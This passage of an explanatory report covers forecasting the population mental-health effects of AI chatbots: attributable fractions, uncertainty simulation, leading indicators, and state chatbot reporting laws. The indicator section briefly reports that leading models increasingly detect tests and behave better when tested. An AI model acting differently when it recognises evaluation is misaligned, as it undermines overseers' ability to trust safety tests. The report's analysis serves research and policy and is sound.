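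Even if the attributable fraction is 0.9%, banning chatbots could prevent more or less than 0.9% of depression. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that better statistics can't settle how to interpret such a number, because that depends on which intervention would remove the exposure and what else it would change. After a ban, some of the 26 million might call a friend, while others might spend the time on Instagram. Zero use may also not be the healthiest level. Burden studies compare blood pressure with an ideal level rather than zero. If a few minutes a week with a chatbot benefited people, the fraction would be larger when measured against that level than against no use.

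### Many people at small risk

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in the 1980s that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of having an affected baby, but they had so many babies that they accounted for half the cases. Mothers aged 40 and over accounted for 13%.

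In the invented country, the most intense 1% of the exposed group is 260,000 people. If chatbots doubled their risk of probable depression from 10% to 20%, there would be 26,000 extra cases, about a ninth of the number from the small shift. Even if chatbots raised their risk to 100%, there would be 234,000 extra cases, only just matching the number from the small shift.

Rose applied the same reasoning to mental health and alcohol. *Public mental health from an international perspective* describes his finding that a population's average drinking closely tracked its share of problem drinkers, and that a fall in the average of only 15 ml a week was associated with considerably fewer problem drinkers. If chatbots' effects follow the same pattern, changing how a chatbot talks to everyone could prevent more depression than finding and protecting its heaviest users. *A Markov chain model for studying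 suicide dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion about suicide prevention, but adds that it holds in practice only if lowering everyone's risk is at least as feasible as helping people who are already ill. Lowering everyone's risk may be unusually feasible for a chatbot company, which can change the default model for all its users at once.

Rose's argument needs care here for two reasons. First, it is about the number of cases, not their severity. The 235,000 people who crossed the cut-off for probable depression were already within 0.05 SD of it, about a third of a point on the PHQ-9, so their symptoms barely changed. Second, multiplying by the population also scales up errors. If a trial overstates harm by 0.05 SD because participants expected to feel worse, the forecast will overstate the number of cases by 235,000.

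### Severe harms on a separate line

The shift in average scores doesn't measure psychosis, which needs a separate estimate based on all chatbot users rather than only those who discuss personal matters. The starting estimates were 1 extra case of new psychosis and 6 of worsened illness per 100,000 users a year. If about half of adults use chatbots, as the Pew Research Center found in the United States, the invented country has 127 million users. Each year, about 1,300 extra people would develop psychosis, with a range from zero to 6,400, and 7,600 would have their illness get worse, with a range from zero to 38,000. If each new episode lasts six months and each worsened one lasts two extra months, these cases add up to about 1,900 person-years of psychosis.

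Burden studies can combine such lines using *disability weights*, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as 0.2 years of healthy life lost. With weights of 0.15 for mild depression and 0.75 for psychosis, close to those in the Global Burden of Disease study, the 235,000 person-years of depression become about 35,000 lost years, and the psychosis becomes about 1,400. On this measure, the small shift in depression is about 25 times as important as the psychosis.

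That ratio depends on assigning the full weight of 0.15 to a person whose score crosses the cut-off after moving only a third of a point. If the weight instead rose steadily, reaching 0.15 at the cut-off for someone who started at the average, all 26 million users would lose a little health and the total would be about 150,000 years. If a third of a point were too small to count as a loss of health, the total would be zero. No trial can show which approach is right, because the approaches reflect different views about whether tiny amounts of distress add up.

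A single total also hides who is affected. If the shift were a benefit of 0.05 SD, it would save about 33,000 years, and the country would show a large net gain even though thousands of people had developed psychosis or got worse. The total would also omit loneliness, which isn't a disease and has no standard weight. Deaths, by contrast, can outweigh everything else. A hundred suicides among people with 45 years left to live would mean 4,500 years lost, three times the psychosis estimate, although nobody yet knows whether chatbots cause or prevent that many. It is safer to publish the separate estimates first and put any weighted total beside them, with the weights stated.

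### Carrying the uncertainty through

A single figure such as 235,000 looks far more certain than it is. The least certain input is the size of the shift. The earlier estimate from chatbot studies was no effect on depressive symptoms after a year, plus or minus 0.1 SD, and the one from social media and home internet was 0.03 SD of harm, with a standard deviation of 0.05 SD. Because the two are about equally uncertain, they are weighted equally, giving an average of 0.015 SD of harm, with a 95% range from 0.054 SD of benefit to 0.084 SD of harm.

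The table gives illustrative ranges for this and three other inputs. Persistence is the share of the shift that remains, on average, over the year. With every input at its central value, the estimate is about 52,000 extra cases. The last column shows how this estimate changes when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Range | Change in cases across the range |
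|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in scores | 0.015 SD worse | 0.054 SD better to 0.084 SD worse | 179,000 fewer to 298,000 more |
| Share of adults exposed | 10% | 5% to 20% | 26,000 to 103,000 more |
| Persistence | 75% | 50% to 100% | 34,000 to 69,000 more |
| Exposed people above the cut-off without chatbots | 10% | 7% to 14% | 40,000 to 66,000 more |

In a simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input, favouring values near the centre where the evidence supports that. It then calculates the number of extra cases and repeats the process many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the forecast's range. With these four inputs drawn independently, the range runs from roughly 210,000 fewer cases to 380,000 more, and about two-thirds of the results show a net harm.

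The shift is by far the most important of the four inputs, and it alone determines whether the result is a harm or a benefit. The other three only multiply it, so doubling one of them changes the result little when the shift is close to zero. This ranking could change as evidence improves. If a large trial established that the shift was exactly 0.05 SD, the share of adults exposed would become the most important input, moving the result from 88,000 to 350,000 extra cases.

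Drawing the inputs independently is a mistake when they depend on each other. A broad definition of exposure, such as ever having complained to ChatGPT about a boss, gives a large exposed share but probably a small average effect. A strict definition gives fewer people, more of them already unwell, and perhaps a larger effect. Independent draws will sometimes pair the 20% share with the worst shift. If the effect is fully persistent, that gives about 800,000 extra cases, twice as many as if the effect were half as large in that broader group. One simple fix is to shrink the average effect by about 30% whenever the exposed share doubles, which narrows the range to between roughly 190,000 fewer cases and 340,000 more. Other links between inputs could widen it, for example if larger shifts also last longer.

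A simulation should also vary assumptions that forecasters tend to treat as fixed, such as the shape of the dose-response curve. Plass and colleagues describe an analysis of deaths from fine-particle air pollution in the Nordic countries in which the total ranged from 1,800 to 18,000 depending on the curve, even though the pollution and health data stayed the same. A chatbot simulation could pick a linear, threshold or peaked curve at random before each run.

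The simulation should also account for bias. *Impact of Alcohol Consumption on Multiple Sclerosis* reports an analysis that corrected for misclassified drinking and for confounding, then repeated the correction in 500 resampled versions of the data to allow for chance, producing 500,000 estimates of the relative risk. A chatbot forecaster could correct for the effect of participants' expectations in the same way, by drawing a different size of bias each time and subtracting it from the trial result.

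### Errors that produce large wrong numbers

Putting an odds ratio into a formula that needs a relative risk is an easy mistake to make, because the two look alike. Perlis and colleagues found that 32.0% of daily AI users and 25.9% of other adults had at least moderate depressive symptoms, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.29. In Levin's formula, with 10.3% exposed, 1.29 gives an attributable fraction of 2.9%. A conversion by Zhang and Yu turns an odds ratio into an approximate relative risk:

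RR = OR / (1 − *P*₀ + *P*₀ × OR)

OR is the odds ratio and *P*₀ is the risk among unexposed people, here 25.9%. The relative risk is then 1.20 and the fraction is 2.0%. In a population of 260 million adults with depression at the survey's rate, that is 1.4 million cases instead of 2 million. *Predictors of fertility preservation awareness and willingness*, a study in China, used odds ratios in Levin's formula for its main results. It used this conversion as a check because one of its outcomes applied to more than half the sample.

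The figure of 1.4 million is still wrong, because the formula requires a causal effect and the same researchers' comparison over time found no clear sign of one. Correcting the odds ratio removes 600,000 cases from the total, but all of the remaining cases may come from treating an association as an effect. A forecaster should determine whether an estimate is causal before checking which kind of ratio it is.

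Another error is to count a pattern of behaviour as an illness. Kirk and colleagues reported a number needed to harm of 23, so if 10 million people use a warm chatbot rather than a cold one, about 435,000 more of them would have the dependency profile, but they should not be counted as patients on that basis.

The same mistake is easy to make with new labels. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites a survey in which 14% of 1,488 American corporate workers reported "AI brain fry", a kind of mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI. Multiplying 14% by the size of the workforce would give millions of self-reports of fatigue, not diagnoses.

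Forecasters can count people twice in several ways. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so 235,000 extra cases of each could be far fewer than 470,000 people. Attributable fractions for different causes don't add up either, because one case can have several causes. Plass and colleagues show that the fractions for heart disease caused by narrowed arteries in the European Union, from diet, blood pressure, smoking and so on, add up to 269%. If the causes act independently, the combined fraction is:

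1 − (1 − AF₁)(1 − AF₂)(1 − AF₃)…

Each AF is the attributable fraction for one cause. The correction reduces the 269% to about 97%, but it hardly matters for fractions as small as 0.9%.

A more serious kind of double counting occurs when one cause works through another. In the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, loneliness fell by about 0.10 SD after people stopped using AI. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues estimated that greater satisfaction with social interactions accounted for 0.054 SD of that fall. A forecaster who added a separate harm from worse social lives to the total effect would count that part twice.

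Finally, multiplying the number of users by an effect per user leaves out any effect on non-users, such as friends who hear from them less. If each of the 26 million users called one non-user less often, and that made the non-user's score 0.01 SD worse, there would be about 46,000 additional cases, a fifth as many as among users. Non-users could also benefit, for instance if a friend who used to call them every night can calm down with a chatbot instead. For now, the forecast should list the effect on non-users separately, with a range that includes zero.

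## Deciding which new evidence should change the forecast

In the simulation for the invented country, the size of the shift in users' depression scores mattered far more than any other input. Most of the data due in the next year or two will cover how many people use chatbots and what they talk about, which can't show whether chatbots leave them better or worse off. A forecaster should therefore expect to revise the estimated number of people exposed fairly often, but to keep the estimated shift unchanged until a good causal study comes out.

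### How far one result should move the forecast

The randomised trials lasted about a month, so nobody knows whether the harms some of them found would persist. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that these effects last a year and a 60% chance that they fade. Researchers then run a year-long trial. It has an 80% chance of finding harm if the effects last and a 20% chance if they fade, because random variation, dropout or participants' expectations could still produce an apparent harm.

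Imagine 100 forecasts like this one. The effects last in 40 of them, and the trial finds harm in 32 of those. They fade in the other 60, but the trial finds harm in 12. Of the 44 trials that find harm, 32 are right, so the forecaster should raise the 40% to 73%:

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.73

The other 56 trials find no harm, and the effect lasts in only eight of them, so a null result should lower the probability of a lasting effect from 40% to 14%. In the invented country, a lasting shift of 0.05 SD means about 235,000 extra cases of probable depression, and a shift that fades completely means none by the end of the year. The expected number of extra cases is therefore 94,000 before the trial, 171,000 after a positive result and 34,000 after a null one.

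How much a finding of harm should raise the forecast depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.8 to 0.2. If a small trial had only a 0.3 chance of detecting a lasting effect, and the same 0.2 chance of a false positive, finding harm would raise the forecast from 40% to 50%, and finding none would lower it to 37%. Two large trials that both found harm would raise it from 40% to 91% if their errors were independent. The errors might not be independent, since participants in both trials would know whether they had given up their chatbot.

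The average of 73% and 14%, weighted by how likely each result is, is 40%. A forecaster who feels sure that the next trial will raise the estimate should raise it now. A real forecast also needs to include the possibility that chatbots do lasting good. In the example, a finding of benefit counts as a null result, but it should lower the estimate of harm more than a result near zero would.

### Ranking the indicators

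While waiting for such a trial, forecasters can watch *leading indicators*, measures that change before the outcome does. The table lists the main candidates roughly in order of usefulness, with suicide and diagnosis statistics last for comparison.

| Indicator | How early it moves | How specific it is to chatbots | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily companionship use and length of use | Months before most health effects | Very | Changed definitions |
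| Tests of model behaviour | At release or before | Very | Simulated users, and models that recognise tests |
| Clinical records that routinely ask about chatbots | Months | Fairly | New questions and publicity |
| Company reports of flagged conversations | Weeks, if companies publish them | Very, though distress may have other causes | Changed detectors |
| Time with others and meals eaten alone | Weeks to months | Barely | Remote work, housing costs, ageing |
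| Helpline and emergency data | Days | Barely | Publicity, and referrals by chatbots |
| Suicide and diagnosis statistics | A year or more | Barely | Many other causes, and revisions |

The first figure to track is the share of adults who use a chatbot daily for companionship, because the total effect grows with it. If that share doubles on an unchanged survey question, the estimated total harm or benefit should roughly double too. Surveys should also ask how many hours people spend and when they started. People with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from giving it up, so growth in the number of long-term users is a reason to widen the forecast range, mostly at the harmful end.

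Researchers can test a model's behaviour on the day of its release. The research group Stanford SPIRALS ran tens of thousands of tests on commercial chatbots and found that they did not reliably respond well to people in crisis. In an earlier test that Mills Rodrigo describes, chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80% of the time. Test scores may become more regular, because NAMI, a large American mental health charity, has announced a project with the psychiatrist John Torous to develop benchmarks (NAMI, 2025).

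A better score may not mean that users are safer. In many tests a second AI plays the user, and the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, points out that nobody has established whether these conversations resemble real ones. It adds that leading models increasingly detect tests and behave better as a result. Repeated measurements of warmth are more closely linked to evidence about people. In the British steering trial, warmer chatbots produced more attachment but no detectable change in emotional health, so a rise in warmth should raise a forecast of emotional dependence and leave a forecast of depression unchanged.

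Time spent with other people changed within two weeks in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment, but such an effect would be hard to see in a national average. If 10% of adults use chatbots daily and each has 0.1 SD less contact with people, the average for all adults falls by 0.01 SD. Comparing age groups or regions where chatbot use grew at different speeds is more informative. Preferences might also change before behaviour does. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle schoolers, and roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. Repeating the question every year would show whether that preference is spreading.

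Suicide statistics arrive late, since final counts take about a year, and they are weak evidence because so much else affects suicide. Even a 1% rise in the American total, almost 500 deaths, would be hard to detect, because chance alone typically moves the difference between two years' totals by about 300, and changes in the economy, drug use or prevention can also affect it. Suppose a rise of 500 would be 1.2 times as likely if chatbots did lasting harm as if they didn't. A forecaster who had put the probability of lasting harm at 40% should then raise it only to 44%.

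Diagnosis statistics have the same weakness. The central estimate for the invented country was 1,300 extra cases of new psychosis a year, but its 260 million adults would have about 78,000 first episodes anyway. An increase of under 2% could easily come from a change in how quickly people get an appointment.

### When a count moves and illness doesn't

Shaddy Saba, a clinical social worker at New York University, told Mills Rodrigo that clinicians who don't ask patients about AI are "flying blind". Routine questions would make hospital records much more useful, but would also cause an apparent surge in cases when clinicians start asking them. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 people with psychosis each year, and 40 of them have discussed their delusions with a chatbot. If clinicians don't ask, perhaps one in ten of these cases is recorded, and a search of the notes finds four. If a new intake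 form raises that to eight in ten, the search finds 32, even though the patients are no more ill and no more of them have discussed their delusions with a chatbot.

The first year with the new form should therefore be treated as a fresh baseline. The hospital also needs to ask patients without psychosis about their chatbot use, because if they use chatbots just as much, the 32 cases are weak evidence about risk. Asking when patients began using chatbots would help identify those who started only after they became ill.

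Publicity can raise a count in a similar way, as it may have done in the Vanderbilt records. Forecasters can check for this by looking at when the reported episodes happened. If many of the new reports concern episodes from a year or two earlier, publicity probably caused much of the rise.

A company that updates its detector for worrying conversations can run the old and new versions on the same week's data. If the old version flags 0.07% of users and the new one flags 0.10%, a later figure of 0.10% from the new version means the share of users flagged hasn't changed since that week.

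Helpline data are also hard to interpret because a rise in calls could be a sign that chatbots are getting safer. If chatbots start to suggest a crisis line earlier in a conversation, more people may call even if no one is more distressed, and some of those calls may save lives.

### What the reporting laws will supply

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, will produce the first regular government data. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027, and the office must post data from the reports online. Each report must include how many times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Oregon and Washington have passed similar requirements, which Gluck compares with California's in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

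| Law | In force | Where the count will appear | When | What operators must detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | State website | Yearly reports from 1 July 2027, starting with 2026 data | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Operator's public report | By 31 December each year | Thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and intent |
| Washington HB 2225 | 1 January 2027 | Operator's website and app | No fixed date; covers the previous calendar year | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including eating disorders |

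The reports required by SB 243 will count crisis referral notifications, not the people who receive them. If one chatbot shows a crisis number once per conversation and another shows it after every worrying message, the second could report ten times as many referrals for equally distressed users. The law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The law also limits the reports to the referral count and the operator's protocols, so they won't include the number of users, and it doesn't specify whether to count only users in California.

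The laws may not cover the same products either. California's definition includes systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, and Gluck thinks it may cover general assistants. Oregon's includes only chatbots that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue. A company might have to report on its assistant in California but not in Oregon.

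A forecaster could still learn something from a change in one company's referrals per user, if the company used the same method in both years and published its user numbers elsewhere. The raw total shouldn't change the forecast. A forecaster would also be wise to check the rules again before July 2027, because California has since expanded its protections for children with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California will also require developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. If people outside the companies can read the audits, they could supply better tests of model behaviour than outsiders can run.

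Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, announced the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition on 20 February 2026, with the University of North Carolina and the Center for Humane Technology among its supporters. The coalition later dropped "Harms" from its name. The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes a conference it held on 19 and 20 October. SmarterArticles reports that participants agreed on seven areas of research, shared research infrastructure, and a literature review that they will keep updating.

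The coalition has been collecting anonymous accounts from adults who noticed significant changes after long use of AI. These accounts can't show how common such changes are, and because the coalition's name includes "harms", people whose lives improved had little reason to contribute. Shared infrastructure could be much more valuable. The Center for Humane Technology suggests modeling it on the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, in which hospitals and insurers keep their own records and return only answers to researchers' queries. A similar system for chatbots would let researchers run the same detector on every company's conversations. It would require the companies' cooperation and has no start date, so a forecast for 2027 shouldn't depend on it.

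### Studies that would move the estimate most

A year-long randomised trial would do the most to narrow the range. The main difficulty, as in the home internet study, would be keeping the roughly 12,500 participants it needs in their assigned groups. If 30% of those told to stop went back to their chatbot, and 10% of the others stopped using theirs, the share using a chatbot would differ by only 60 percentage points between the groups. An effect of 0.05 SD would then look like 0.03 SD, and the trial would need nearly 35,000 people. Paying 6,250 people to go without AI for a year would also cost $13 million at the $40 a week that the ChatGPT deactivation experiment offered.

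A chatbot company could run a cheaper trial by giving randomly chosen users a less warm or less flattering model for a year and surveying everyone in the trial. This would measure the effect of changing the chatbot, which matters to regulators, but not the effect of having one.

State laws will create natural experiments because they begin at different times. New York, Oregon and Washington have rules that take effect on 1 January 2027, while Nebraska's start on 1 July, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill, so that state could serve as a comparison. The rules also vary in strength. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists Connecticut and Washington as requiring hourly reminders to minors that they are talking to AI, and several other states as requiring one every three hours.

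New York's law is probably the best test of an age limit, since it bans a dozen kinds of companion feature for under-18s. Researchers could compare the change among 16- and 17-year-olds with the change among 18- and 19-year-olds, then see whether the gap differs from the one in a state without such a law. But if 3% of the younger group use companions heavily and the law makes them 0.2 SD better off, the average for the whole age group improves by only 0.006 SD. Detecting that would take a survey of almost 900,000 people. Recruiting a few thousand heavy users across both states would be far easier, and the baseline survey would have to be done before January.

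The comparison could also fail if companies find it simpler to apply the strictest rule everywhere, because the comparison state would then change too. Adults in California may not be a clean comparison group either, because Adam's Law requires operators to determine every user's age or protect everyone as a minor (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). California also passed limits on addictive social media features for under-16s in the same month, so a later improvement among teenagers there could come from either law. As with Australia's social media restrictions, researchers should confirm that chatbot use fell before they interpret any result on mental health.

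Outages and sudden model withdrawals are useful evidence because users don't choose when they happen. If calls to helplines rose during a six-hour ChatGPT outage, and only in places where many people use it, that would be fairly good evidence that some people had been using it in place of a helpline or had become distressed at losing it. But a six-hour outage can't show what a year without ChatGPT would do. Permanent withdrawals can tell us more about long-term effects if researchers follow the users for long enough.

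### Distress when a companion disappears

The largest study of such withdrawals is *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, September 2026). It identified 30 occasions since February 2023 when a company shut down, restricted or altered an AI that people used for companionship. Examples include the closure of the companion app Soulmate, OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, and Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. For 19 of these events, the team ran automatic classifiers on 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They adjusted for existing trends and for changes over the same period in Reddit communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

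After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, with a 95% interval from a 1% decrease to a 25% increase. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would afterwards. Suicidal expression rose more when users lost something that had sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play. Loneliness rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

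These results are based on posts, and the share of distressed posts can rise because upset users post more often, even if no more people are upset. The classifiers might also mistake a complaint that a company "killed" someone's companion for something more serious. Except when users lost access completely, the team included only events with a documented negative reaction, so the study can't show how often changes to a chatbot upset people.

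Even if every distressed post were sincere, the posts wouldn't show that using the companion had been harmful, because people feel terrible both when they lose a good friend and when they give up cigarettes. The table follows two invented users on a loneliness scale where higher scores are worse.

| | Helped by the companion | Harmed by the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Before using it | 50 | 50 |
| While using it | 45 | 55 |
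| Two weeks after losing it | 52 | 62 |
| Six months after losing it | 50 | 50 |

Both users become 7 points lonelier when the companion disappears. To tell them apart, a forecaster has to compare their loneliness six months later with their loneliness during use, because one ends up 5 points lonelier without the companion and the other 5 points less lonely. The data from Do and colleagues stop after 14 days. A forecaster should expect distress in those two weeks whether companions help or harm, so the probability ratio is close to 1 and the 40% should barely change.

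The study is better evidence about the harm of withdrawing a companion suddenly. Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons, and more are likely as the new state laws take effect. A forecast of those laws' effects should include some short-term distress, even if the forecaster expects users to be better off a year later. After the initial rise, stress eased at a rate that would cancel the rise in about two weeks, but that rate is uncertain.

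### What should raise or lower the estimate

The thresholds below are judgements. They are most useful if a forecaster writes them down before the data arrive. "Harm" means net harm, so a large enough change in the last column could change the estimate from net harm to net benefit.

| Indicator | Source | Frequency | Raises estimated harm | Lowers estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-long randomised trial | Universities or chatbot companies | None scheduled | Users who keep their chatbot do worse by 0.05 SD or more | No difference, or they do better |
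| Staggered state laws | Surveys of heavy users in several states | Baseline before 1 January 2027, then yearly | Use falls and users improve relative to other states | Use falls and users get worse for six months or more |
| Model withdrawals | Surveys that follow the same users | After each event | Users better off after six months than during use | Users worse off after six months than during use |
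| Daily companionship use | National surveys with an unchanged question | Once or twice a year | Share rises, if the central estimate is a harm | Share falls, if the central estimate is a harm |
| Warmth and flattery of new models | Independent tests | Each major release | Both rise (for dependence only) | Both fall (for dependence only) |
| Clinical records | Hospitals that ask every patient | Yearly | Heavy use before symptoms is more common in new psychosis patients than in similar patients | No difference between the groups |
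| Flagged conversations | Company reports | Irregular | Rate per user rises by a quarter with the same detector | Rate per user falls by a quarter with the same detector |
| Crisis referrals | California, Oregon and Washington reports | Yearly from 2027 | No change on this evidence alone | No change on this evidence alone |
| Time with others and meals alone | Time-use and wellbeing surveys | Yearly | Contact falls most where chatbot use grew fastest | Contact holds up or rises where use grew fastest |
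| Helpline and emergency data | Helplines and the CDC | Daily to monthly | Distress falls during long outages, only where use is high | Distress rises during long outages, only where use is high |
| Suicide deaths | CDC | Yearly, final after about a year | No change without a comparison group | No change without a comparison group |
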